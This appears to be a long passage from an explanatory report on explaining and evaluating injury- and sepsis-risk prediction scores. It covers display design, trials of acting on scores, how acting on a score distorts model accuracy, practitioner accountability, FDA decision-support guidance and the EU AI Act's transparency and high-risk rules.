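Text that a language model writes from scratch for each player is the riskiest format. It can change from day to day when nothing about the player has changed, and it can make a bad prediction sound well reasoned. In *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar recommend assessing faithfulness separately from what users think of an explanation. This is especially important here because fluent text is easy to like. A club that wants to use a language model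 could limit it to rewording approved sentences and check that every number stays the same.

Practitioners don't always read explanations, whatever the format. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations that slowed them down or seemed redundant, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Asking practitioners for a quick judgement before they see the score might make them less likely to use explanations only as confirmation. A physiotherapist could do this just for the few players who are already coming in for an examination, rather than for all 25.

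### Two displays for the footballer

The first display is a poor one:

> HIGH INJURY RISK: 12.3%
>
> This player is in danger because of excessive high-speed running, poor sleep and last season's hamstring injury. Returning to normal running will cut the risk by 30%. Recommended: modified training today.

The display is short, clear and easy to act on, and practitioners would probably rate it highly. The factors and the 30% come from the model. But "because" and "will cut" present the model's associations as causes, and the recommendation depends entirely on that causal reading. The decimal place suggests a precision that no injury model has. The display also doesn't mention the three unanswered questionnaires, or that most players with this score stay fit.

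The better display assumes that the club has checked the model against its own past seasons. The measurements are invented.

> Muscle injury in the next 7 days: about 12%
>
> About 12 of every 100 players with this score get injured, and 88 do not. Past results at this club are consistent with a true rate between 7% and 20%.
>
> Last four weeks: 4%, 4%, 5%, 12%. The model's baseline is 4%.

| What moved the score | Player's value | Can anyone change it? | Does changing it prevent injury? |
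|---|---|---|---|
| Raised it most: hamstring injury | Last season | No, but staff can treat weakness | Trials support some exercise programmes |
| Raised it: high-speed running | 900 m this week, usually 600 m | Yes, the coach | Unknown, no trial of cutting it |
| Raised it: sleep | 2 out of 5, usually 4 | Partly, the player | Unknown, may be a sign of pain |
| Raised it a little: age | 31 | No | Not applicable |
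| Lowered it: readiness | 4 out of 5 | Only by a real change in how the player feels | Unknown |

> The model's inputs did not include answers to three questionnaires, any physical examination, or the reason for the extra running. The suggested checks before training are to examine the hamstring, ask about sleep, and find out why running rose. These factors explain the score, but they do not show what a lighter session would achieve.

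The range of 7% to 20% assumes that 12 of 100 earlier player-weeks with similar scores ended in injury. Both thresholds calculated earlier, 7.5% and 15%, fall within this range, so practitioners can't use the score to decide whether to lighten the session. The range is probably too narrow, because several of those weeks would have come from the same players. It also applies to players with this score as a group, not to this player individually.

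The second display takes longer to read, which matters on a busy morning. The coach could see only the risk, the trend and the last two lines, and the physiotherapist could click to open the table. The wording should be the same in both versions, so that nobody changes "raised the score" to "caused the risk" when passing it on. The second display is also untested. The sonographers' explanations looked sensible too, but they made four of ten people less accurate.

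### A test that includes wrong scores

A league or a group of clubs could compare the better display with the bare score in about an hour of each practitioner's time:

1. Collect 30 past player-weeks and remove the names. Leave 16 as they are. In ten, introduce a fault that makes the score wrong, such as a GPS session counted twice. In the other four, keep the correct score but attach another player's list of factors.
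2. Make sure the records on the screen contain enough information for a careful person to spot each fault. Otherwise the test measures luck.
3. Recruit the people who will use the tool, including coaches. Tell them that some scores will be wrong, but not how many or which.
4. For each case, have them write down their own estimate of the risk and their plan for the session. Then show the score, with the better display for a random half of the cases and without an explanation for the rest. Balance the faulty cases between the two halves and mix up the order, so that the correct ones don't all come first.
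5. Ask for a final estimate, a final plan and a confidence rating, and record the time taken.
6. Report the weight of advice and the share of changed plans separately for correct scores, wrong scores and wrong lists. Report each person's results as well as the averages.

The number of cases with wrong scores largely determines what differences between displays the test can detect. Suppose practitioners adopt the wrong plan in 40% of these cases when they see the bare score and in 25% when they see the better display. The test would need about 150 judgements of wrong scores with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If each practitioner judges five wrong scores with each display, that requires 30 practitioners, or somewhat more if some follow nearly every score and others almost none. A test with ten practitioners could easily miss this difference.

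The organisers should decide before the test what result would make them reject the display. A reasonable rule is to reject it if people follow more wrong scores with it than without an explanation, even if they prefer it and feel more confident. If it passes, the clubs should repeat the test with new cases after a season, because by then staff may have stopped reading the table.

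## Testing whether acting on the score prevents injury or illness

A display that helps practitioners reject wrong scores may still not reduce players' injuries. To find out whether acting on a score prevents injuries or deaths, researchers have to compare how often they occur among people who act on it and similar people who don't. Lindskog and colleagues reviewed 97 studies in sport and found only one that made this comparison, although 42 used explanation methods such as SHAP values.

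### A season of daily risk scores

*Association between the use of daily injury risk estimation feedback (I-REF)* (Dandrieux, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) followed competitive track and field athletes in France for 38 weeks. The athletes filled in questionnaires every morning and evening about sleep, fatigue, pain, mood, training and injuries. From the fifth week, anyone who completed both questionnaires could see their estimated injury risk for the next day, from 0% to 100%. A random forest calculated this risk from 26 inputs, and the researchers retrained the model every week.

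The website also showed the model's AUC and how much each input had raised or lowered the athlete's score. Each evening, athletes rated from 0 to 100 how much they had used the score to adapt their training, and the average rating was 36.

The AUC averaged 0.63, about the same as for the rugby and basketball models described earlier. The main outcome was injury burden, the number of days with an injury per 1,000 hours of athletics. For each extra point of reported use, the burden was 0.992 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.977 to 1.007). For ten extra points, it was about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 7% higher. Reported use also had no clear association with whether athletes got injured, how soon they got injured or how often.

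A secondary analysis of the 76 athletes with a response rate of at least 9% gave a more hopeful result, a ratio of 0.981 per point (0.965 to 0.998). The paper reports this as a 19% lower burden for every ten points, which is ten times the 1.9% reduction for one point. But ratios compound, so the correct figure is 0.981¹⁰, or 0.83, a reduction of about 17% (interval 2% to 30%).

Even 17% is hard to believe, mainly because so many athletes dropped out. Of 897 eligible athletes, 564 began the first four weeks, 174 reached the period with risk scores, and 112 answered at least once during it. Those 112 completed both questionnaires on only 31% of days. The study's protocol, *Relationship between a daily injury risk estimation feedback (I-REF)* (Dandrieux, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), cites an earlier French season in which 65% of athletes reported an injury. Only 37.5% did so in this study,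 so many injuries may have gone unrecorded.

The researchers tested how much the missing days could change the result. When they assumed that athletes had used the score fully on those days and stayed healthy, the ratio fell to 0.919 per point, or 57% fewer injury days over ten points. When they assumed full use and an injury on every missing day, it rose to 1.054, or 69% more injury days over ten points. Neither assumption is realistic, but the missing days could have a larger effect than a 17% difference.

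Athletes also decided for themselves how much to use the score. Those who used it most may have been more careful in other ways, such as stopping when something hurt. Injury can also lower reported use, because an athlete who can't train has no training to adapt and may answer 0 for weeks. That would link low use with more injury days even if the score were useless.

The 9% cut-off was not part of the original plan. The researchers had intended to analyse athletes who answered every questionnaire, but no athlete did, so they repeated the analysis at every minimum response rate from 0% to 100%. Excluding people with almost no data is sensible, but a p-value of 0.027 at one cut-off is weak evidence when there are so many overlapping analyses. Dandrieux and colleagues accept that the result may be due to chance and call for randomised trials.

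The study provides even less evidence about the explanations, because every athlete who saw a score could also see the list of inputs. Nobody recorded how athletes changed their training. Some may have rested after a high score and others trained harder after a low one.

### The randomised trial that followed

Several of the same researchers then designed I-ReductAI, a randomised trial that Iatropoulos, Dandrieux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Effect of an unsupervised multidomain intervention integrating education, exercises, psychological techniques*. Half the athletes train as usual for 20 weeks. The other half also get access to a website with four components:

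- 12 short videos about injuries and how to prevent them
- exercise programmes of 7 to 10 minutes, designed for the athlete's event
- 12 audio recordings for managing stress and anxiety
- a daily injury risk, with the model's AUC and each input's Shapley share

The researchers planned to recruit 784 athletes, enough to detect a 30% reduction in injury risk over the last 14 weeks. They recruited 643, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effect of an Unsupervised Multi-domain Intervention on Injury Risk Reduction in Athletics*, a copy of the registry entry. Follow-up was due to end in July 2025. The entry still described the trial as "active, not recruiting" in early 2026, and the researchers do not appear to have published any results.

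Even if the trial clearly succeeded, it would not show whether the risk score helped. To plan the trial, Iatropoulos and colleagues drew on earlier studies in which online education reduced injury risk by about 40%, and exercises reduced it by about 60% after the first six weeks. Either could produce a 30% reduction without the score. A 30% reduction could also hide harm from the score. If the other three components cut the risk by 36% and the score raised it by 10%, the package would still cut it by about 30%, because 0.64 × 1.10 is about 0.70.

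The researchers decided against testing each component separately because injuries have many interacting causes. That is a good reason to test the package, but they could also have tested the score separately in a factorial trial. They would have randomly assigned athletes to receive either the videos, exercises and recordings or none of these, and independently to receive the score or not. The website records who opens the score page, but comparing frequent visitors with other athletes would bring back the problem of self-selection.

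Low use of the website could also hide a benefit. *How to Reduce the Risk of Injuries in Track and Field?* describes an earlier athletics trial in which researchers asked the exercise group to do a programme twice a week. Only 8.8% did so, and about 65% of each group got injured.

Missed questionnaires may be a bigger problem. The main analysis stops following an athlete at the first missed daily questionnaire, and every athlete in the earlier cohort missed some. If athletes stop answering when something begins to hurt, the analysis will drop them just before their injuries.

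### A school football programme and feedback for runners

*Effect of a sports-medicine–guided football program on physical fitness in adolescents* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the situation of a coach who has an explained score. The trial compared two versions of physical education for 195 Chinese pupils with an average age of 14. For ten weeks, one group had a football programme with a standard warm-up, lessons on injury prevention, and individual feedback from a model with SHAP values. The other had ordinary lessons with callisthenics, ball games and light running.

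No pupil in either group got injured, so the trial can't show whether the feedback prevented injuries. Lung capacity, estimated aerobic fitness and running improved more in the football group, but school administrators assigned whole classes to the groups without randomisation. The researchers acknowledge that more intense exercise may explain part of the difference, but they did not measure how hard the pupils exercised. The paper also gives two different baseline 50-metre times for the football group's girls, 9.21 seconds in one table and 9.89 in another. Their time at the end of the trial was 9.01 seconds, so they improved by either 0.20 or 0.88 seconds.

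The model was a poor choice for these pupils. Shi and colleagues trained it on 1,301 player-season records from adult professional football, and it predicted how many days an injury would last rather than the chance of getting one. Its most influential inputs included total minutes played and matches in the squad, which mean little in a school lesson. A SHAP list could describe this model accurately and still be irrelevant to a 14-year-old. The paper's discussion presents the approach as effective for injury prevention, but its conclusion is more accurate because it is limited to greater awareness of risk.

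The best-designed sports trial of feedback tested spoken running instructions, not a risk score. In *The Effect of Wearable-Based Real-Time Feedback on Running Injuries and Running Performance*, Van Hooren, Plasqui and Meijer (2024) gave pressure-sensing insoles to 220 recreational runners in the Netherlands. All the runners could see their distance and speed, and a summary after each run. A randomly chosen half also heard instructions while running, such as to take more steps per minute. These were meant to reduce the load on the most heavily loaded part of the leg. Because both groups wore the same device, the trial could in principle isolate the effect of the instructions.

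Many runners did not use the setting they were assigned. Only 35 of the 110 assigned to feedback had it switched on for at least 60% of their sessions, while six runners in the comparison group used it that much. The results depend on how the researchers accounted for this. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means fewer injuries with feedback for the same distance run.

| Comparison | All injuries (95% interval) | Injuries over 7 days (95% interval) |
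|---|---|---|
| Runners as assigned | 1.11 (0.65 to 1.91) | 1.90 (0.88 to 4.07) |
| Runners by the feedback they used | 0.53 (0.26 to 1.05) | 0.70 (0.28 to 1.73) |
| Only runners who followed their assignment | 0.67 (0.32 to 1.43) | 1.29 (0.48 to 3.50) |

The paper concludes that feedback may reduce injuries, based mainly on the 0.53. That result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.03), which does not test for harm. The two-sided p-value is 0.07.

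Van Hooren and colleagues argue that most wrong settings were accidental, and that runners who used the right ones were similar in age, sex and weight to those who didn't. But people who get an app to work may also be more careful about their training. Only the comparison of runners as assigned fully preserves the randomisation, and it shows no benefit. However, so few runners got the intended feedback that we can learn little from this comparison about what the instructions would do if everyone received them.

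### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have far more events to study. Henry and colleagues report that TREWS, the sepsis system whose users they interviewed, issued 31,591 alerts at five American hospitals over two years. Staff recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those with a recorded evaluation.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the main outcome study, by Adams and colleagues, which covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that prompt responses came with an 18.2% relative reduction in mortality and that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.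 These figures suggest mortality was about 15% with a prompt response and 18% without one.

This is encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late responses. Staff may respond late when a ward is short of nurses, and the shortage itself could raise mortality. They may also respond fastest to patients with typical symptoms, who could be easier to treat. Because the study compared fast responses with slow ones, it can't show what the information on the alert page contributed, so the effect of TREWS's explanations on survival is unknown.

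Treating more patients promptly doesn't always lead to fewer deaths, so a hospital that measures only prompt treatment may count a score as a success when it hasn't reduced mortality. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* compared 176 patients screened with a hospital's own score with 303 patients screened by standard criteria. With the score, 79.5% got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 61.4%, and patients reached intensive care nine hours sooner. But neither the median time to antibiotics (45 minutes with the score and 50 with standard criteria) nor 28-day mortality differed significantly.

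An alert also achieves little if staff ignore it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. It suggests that TREWS did better largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it. That is plausible, but the commentary notes that the two systems also differ in their training data, definition of sepsis and institutional support.

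### How acting on a score changes the data

If a club acts on a high score and prevents an injury, it records a high score and no injury, which looks like a false alarm. Suppose a model gives 100 player-weeks an injury risk of 12% and another 900 a risk of 3%, and both figures are correct if nobody acts on them. The club then gives the high-risk group lighter sessions. The table shows what happens if these sessions halve the risk, and what happens if they raise it by half because players lose fitness.

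| | Nobody acts | Lighter sessions help | Lighter sessions harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the high-risk group | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Injuries in total | 39 | 33 | 45 |
| Apparent false alarms | 88 | 94 | 82 |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The AUC is highest when the club's policy is harming its players, so an analyst who saw only the AUC would recommend keeping that policy and replacing the model that was preventing injuries.

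Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their main example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to select for treatment the patients most likely to survive six months, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

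Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, six-month survival is 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts they will die sooner. Their survival falls to 20%, which lowers average survival from 50% to 40%. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because withholding treatment widens the difference in survival between the two groups.

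The AUC can also fall when acting on the score causes more injuries. Suppose every player used to do hamstring exercises that prevented injuries, and the club now reserves them for high-risk players. Injuries rise in the low-risk group, the gap between the groups narrows and the AUC falls. To interpret a change in AUC, the club needs to know what it did for each group before and after it started using the model. The proofs cover a simple case with two groups and a previous policy that treated everyone or no one, and changes in a real squad or hospital can hide these patterns.

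Calibration also looks worse when acting on the score prevents injury or illness. In the first example, the score of 12% would seem twice as high as it should be. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple case, if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, using it has not changed outcomes.

Retraining can then undo the benefit. A model trained on the new records will estimate the high-risk players' risk at 6%. If the club's decision threshold is 7.5%, the coach returns them to normal sessions and their risk goes back to 12%. The next retraining raises the scores again. The French model's weekly updates could have had a similar problem, because its later versions were fitted partly to data from athletes who may have changed their training in response to earlier scores.

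Adding each lighter session to the model as an input is a first step, but staff choose these sessions for reasons that may not be in the data. A randomised comparison group is better because it shows what happens without the score. In I-ReductAI, the researchers could train each model update only on the athletes who never see a risk score.

The data can also reflect what practitioners already suspect. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when evaluators used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from signs in the data that staff already suspected sepsis. An injury model could likewise rate a player as high risk because a scan is booked, when the physiotherapist who booked it already knows the player is at high risk.

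### Separating the score from its explanation

To measure what an explanation adds, a trial needs three groups:

| Group | What staff see |
|---|---|
| Usual care | No score |
| Score alone | The risk and its recent trend |
| Score with explanation | The same risk and trend, with the list of factors |

Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the score, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the explanation. All three groups should answer the same questionnaires and wear the same GPS units, because recording sleep or pain can change what athletes do. Dandrieux and colleagues say this may have happened in their study, where athletes could see their own answers on a dashboard.

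In team sport, the organisers should randomly assign whole clubs rather than individual players, because a coach who sees explanations for some players will probably apply the same ideas to the others. The software should fix each club's display so that nobody can switch it by accident, as the runners did. Medical staff who don't know which display a club has should confirm the injuries. The main analysis should compare clubs as assigned, with any cut-offs for missing data chosen in advance.

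Staff should also record every change to a session and the reason for it, which the workload-ratio trial did not do. If the explanation makes no difference to injuries, these records can show whether coaches ignored it or made changes that did not work. Trials should also measure lost training, because an explanation that prevented no injuries would still be useful if it saved players from unnecessary rest.

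It is difficult to make such a test large enough. A club with one injury a week over a 40-week season contributes 40 injuries a year. The table gives the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of the groups.

| True difference in injuries | Injuries needed | Club seasons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 16 |
| 10% | 2,800 | 71 |
| 5% | 11,900 | 298 |

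Adding a third group raises the number of club seasons needed by half, and differences between clubs raise it further. The effect of the explanation alone is probably among the smallest in the table, because both groups being compared already have the score. No single league could easily run such a trial. A realistic plan for football would first test the score against usual care, and use experiments on practitioners' decisions to choose the display.

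Hospitals could run the full trial much sooner. Detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 15% to 13% takes about 4,700 patients in each group, or 14,000 across all three groups. If each confirmed TREWS alert was for a different patient, its five hospitals could enrol that many in less than three years. A hospital that already relies on an alert may be unwilling to withhold it, but it could randomise whether the page shows an explanation. That comparison would take less than two years and cost little.

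### What to monitor after launch

A club or hospital that starts using a score without such a trial still needs to know whether the score is helping. Accuracy alone can't show this, so the records have to include what people did in response to the score and what happened afterwards.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| All injuries, days lost and hours of training | Shows whether players are better off overall, including those with low scores |
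| The score staff saw and what they did next | Helps explain a change in AUC or calibration |
| Training that players missed or did at lower intensity | Shows the cost of acting |
| Share of scores opened, and time until someone responds | Reveals whether staff have stopped paying attention |
| Share of inputs missing | Reveals whether athletes have stopped answering |
| Changes to the model, sensors or definition of injury | Helps separate a real change from a change in measurement |

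A hospital study would measure deaths, transfers to intensive care and unnecessary antibiotics instead of the sports outcomes. People can soon stop entering the data a score needs. The 112 athletes in the French cohort completed both questionnaires on 87% of days in the first four weeks, but on 31% of days after that.

Comparing a club's injuries before and after it introduces a risk score is unreliable. A club that expects 40 injuries a season could easily have anywhere from 28 to 52 by chance, and a new coach or a busier fixture list could also change the total. Clubs that use the same scoring tool should therefore pool their records. If they plan to introduce it gradually, they can draw lots to decide which clubs start first, and the clubs still waiting provide a fair comparison group until they start too.

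Before each retraining, analysts should check how often staff acted on the previous scores. If staff often did, the new model's estimates may reflect the effects of those actions rather than the players' natural risk. Analysts can estimate that risk more reliably if staff handle some randomly chosen cases without seeing the score. Withholding the score is easier to justify while nobody knows whether acting on it helps, and staff should still examine any player who reports pain.

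## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

Until trials show whether acting on a score helps, a practitioner who follows or overrides one has to justify the decision without that evidence. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was right. If the footballer trains normally with a 12% risk and tears a hamstring, the decision may still have been right, because most players with that score stay fit. Courts generally judge a clinical decision by whether it was reasonable given what the practitioner could have known at the time.

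### Answering for a decision without an explained model

In 2025, researchers in Toronto published an ethical framework for using AI predictions in intensive care that does not require the model to be explainable. They interviewed ten doctors, three nurses, two respiratory therapists and a machine-learning specialist, mainly from one children's hospital. The interviews used an invented case of a four-month-old baby who had trisomy 18, a serious genetic condition, and had just had heart surgery. Participants first made their own plan for removing the baby's breathing tube. They then saw a model's prediction that the baby had a 60% chance of not needing the tube again within 48 hours, along with seven displays about the model.

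Nearly all of them considered the prediction broadly legitimate but decided to leave the tube in, because they could do more to prepare the baby first. The framework asks clinicians to think about six subjects:

- the medical evidence about the condition
- the patient's situation, the family's wishes and the local unit
- how the evidence applies to this patient
- how the developers built and tested the model
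- whether the model uses the right clinical information
- what the model leaves out about the patient's situation

They then weigh the benefits and harms in light of the goals of care. The same 60% can therefore support different decisions for two children, for example if doctors could reinsert the tube in one but have agreed not to in the other.

Participants most consistently wanted to know how well the model had performed on patients in their own unit. Many saw an explanation of the prediction as more of a curiosity, though some refused to accept a black box. Two of the displays contradicted each other about whether trisomy 18 affected the risk, and many participants didn't notice. When the interviewers pointed out the contradiction, some assumed the model's output reflected something they didn't know. The researchers have not tested whether the framework improves decisions, and the hospital's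 strong ethics culture may have influenced the answers.

The opposing view, held by one of the Dutch clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed, is that practitioners can't answer for a decision based on a model whose reasons they can't inspect. Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it, and a physiotherapist who has only a risk score of 12% has no reasons to defend or correct.

This objection is strongest when an examination finds nothing and the score is the only reason left to act. But a SHAP list doesn't justify the lighter session, because it only explains the score. A better justification would be the score's record of predicting injuries at the club, together with evidence that lighter sessions prevent them.

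Practitioners need to know which information the score already includes. A physiotherapist who worries about last season's hamstring injury might add it to the 12%, although the score already includes it. Multiplying the odds by 1.82 a second time would raise the estimate to 20%. Soreness that the physiotherapist finds this morning is new information, because the examination wasn't an input to the model. A plain list of inputs is enough to prevent double counting, even without SHAP values.

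The best reasons for overriding a score are facts missing from the model's data or errors in that data, such as a GPS session that the software counted twice. The practitioner should write down the score, what they checked, what they knew that wasn't in the data, and what they decided. This note can justify either overriding the score or following it.

### The American test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts clinical decision support that meets four conditions, which the agency explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the conditions are part of the law:

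1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a blood pressure reading.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

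FDA recommends that suppliers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients, and by describing the inputs in plain language. Suppliers should also summarise the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and anything unknown, such as missing values. Suppliers can use other approaches if these also allow an independent review.

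One of the FDA's examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth condition because the supplier doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, doesn't give enough detail about the development and validation data, and doesn't show which key variables influenced the recommendation. A SHAP list could help with the key variables, but the software would still fail for the other two reasons.

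FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, even if it clearly explains the basis for its alerts.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient about some risk scores. FDA's 2022 version had drawn criticism for imposing conditions that, according to critics, the law did not contain, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes. Software that gives one specific output still fails the third condition. But FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include risk scores:

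| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA does intend to |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

QRISK and PREVENT resemble the score in the top left cell. The FDA also treats software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily measurements as a device, so the heart failure prototype that Haas and colleagues tested would probably count as a device in the United States. The guidance doesn't define how soon an event must be for a decision to count as time-critical, and the footballer's seven-day score falls between the 24 hours and 90 days in the examples.

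A model that nobody can review is legal in the United States, but its supplier must follow the device rules. How much regulation a model needs therefore depends on whether anyone can review it. The law does not settle whether a doctor may ethically use a model that nobody can review.

### What the AI Act asks for

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk through product law or through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as employment and the management of workers. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the Medical Devices Regulation as an example of a product law that counts, provided the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Most hospital risk scores that are high-risk will probably qualify through product law, although Annex III also lists emergency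 patient triage.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so the duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. Tools on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether regular retraining, like the weekly updates in the French athletics study, would count as a significant change.

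#### Duties to the people who use the system

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that not every system needs this ability.

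*Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, treats explainability techniques as one way to help meet Article 13. A SHAP list could help, but it doesn't include the model's accuracy, and staff can't interpret it correctly unless the supplier gives the baseline.

Article 14 requires the supplier to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires the hospital or club to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A well-trained physiotherapist may still lack that authority if the coach routinely overrules them.

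Clubs and hospitals that use AI, whether or not it is high-risk, already have a further duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Teaching staff to read the score and its baseline would be a good start.

#### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the hospital or club for a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems in Annex III, so it won't help most hospital patients whose risk score is classed as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

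A SHAP list alone would not satisfy this right, because it explains the score but not how the coach used it. If the coach leaves the footballer out of the team, a suitable explanation might be that the 12% score prompted an examination, the physiotherapist found hamstring weakness, and the coach acted on that finding. If the coach acted on the score alone, the explanation should include that fact and the main factors behind the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively, which would require at least this much detail.

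Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the EU did not postpone that part of the Act. But the EU did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

None of the American or European texts discussed here mentions SHAP, so the last column of this table is an interpretation that no authority has confirmed.

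| Text | What people must be able to understand | Would a SHAP list be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth condition | The basis of the recommendation, including inputs, method, data and test results | No, but it can show the key variables |
| Article 13 | What the output means and how to use it | No, but it can help if the instructions give the baseline and accuracy |
| Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | No, but it can be one of the tools for interpretation |
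| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, because it leaves out the decision |

### When an injury score is a medical device

In both the United States and the EU, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. According to FDA, an activity monitor is not a medical device if its maker doesn't intend or market it for a medical purpose. The agency continues its policy of not regulating low-risk general wellness products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. An app that shows distance and tiredness to help players get fitter is probably a fitness product. If its maker claims the same app can predict hamstring tears so that staff can prevent them, it looks much more like a medical device. FDA's guidance on decision support has no example of a sports injury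 score, so this remains uncertain.

Software with a medical purpose can qualify for the American exemption only if it is for licensed, registered or certified health professionals. These include physiotherapists but not normally coaches, so a score could lose the exemption when it is shown to a coach instead of a physiotherapist.

Software that uses continuous sensor readings fails the first condition, because those readings count as a pattern. But FDA accepts software that uses the average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up. A footballer's weekly running distance is closer to that average than to a raw GPS trace. The software in FDA's example shows the patient's averages over time beside those of similar patients and reports how many days of data are missing, and an injury score could do the same.

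Under the European Medical Devices Regulation, the medical purposes that make software a device include predicting and preventing disease. For injury, the regulation lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. A supplier could therefore argue that forecasting a healthy player's muscle tear is not a medical purpose. That argument would be weaker for Greenberg and colleagues' knee rehabilitation software, which guides the treatment of an existing injury. No court or regulator appears to have settled whether a seven-day injury score is a medical device.

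The label "fitness product" may only mean that no regulator has checked the supplier's evidence, so clubs shouldn't take it as a sign that a score is safe to act on.

### When scoring a player counts as monitoring a worker

A professional footballer is usually an employee, so an injury score could be high-risk under the EU AI Act even if it is not a medical device. Point 4(b) of Annex III, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI used to make decisions about the terms of work, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour.

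In May 2026, the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Act exempts tools for minor tasks such as organising records, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that these exemptions don't cover systems that profile people. An injury score evaluates a person's health from their data, so it probably counts as profiling.

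The examples on the Commission's *Employment* page don't include athletes, but some are close enough to suggest an answer:

| How the club uses the score | Closest example or wording | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Only the player sees it, as voluntary feedback | Feedback on voluntary training that only the employee receives is not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| Medical staff use it to choose whom to examine | None | Unclear |
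| The coach uses it to set individual sessions or pick the team | Software that allocates a law firm's work using behaviour scores is high-risk | Probably high-risk |
| The club uses it to judge a transfer target | Software that tests the eyesight of pilot candidates is high-risk | Probably high-risk |
| The club uses it to decide whether to end a contract | Point 4(b) names termination | Very probably high-risk |

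A score meant to protect health is arguably not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate performance or behaviour. That argument is reasonable when only medical staff use the score, but harder to defend once the score determines who trains and plays, since that is the player's job. The guidelines won't settle the matter, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The law is even less clear for athletes without an employment contract, such as many track and field athletes.

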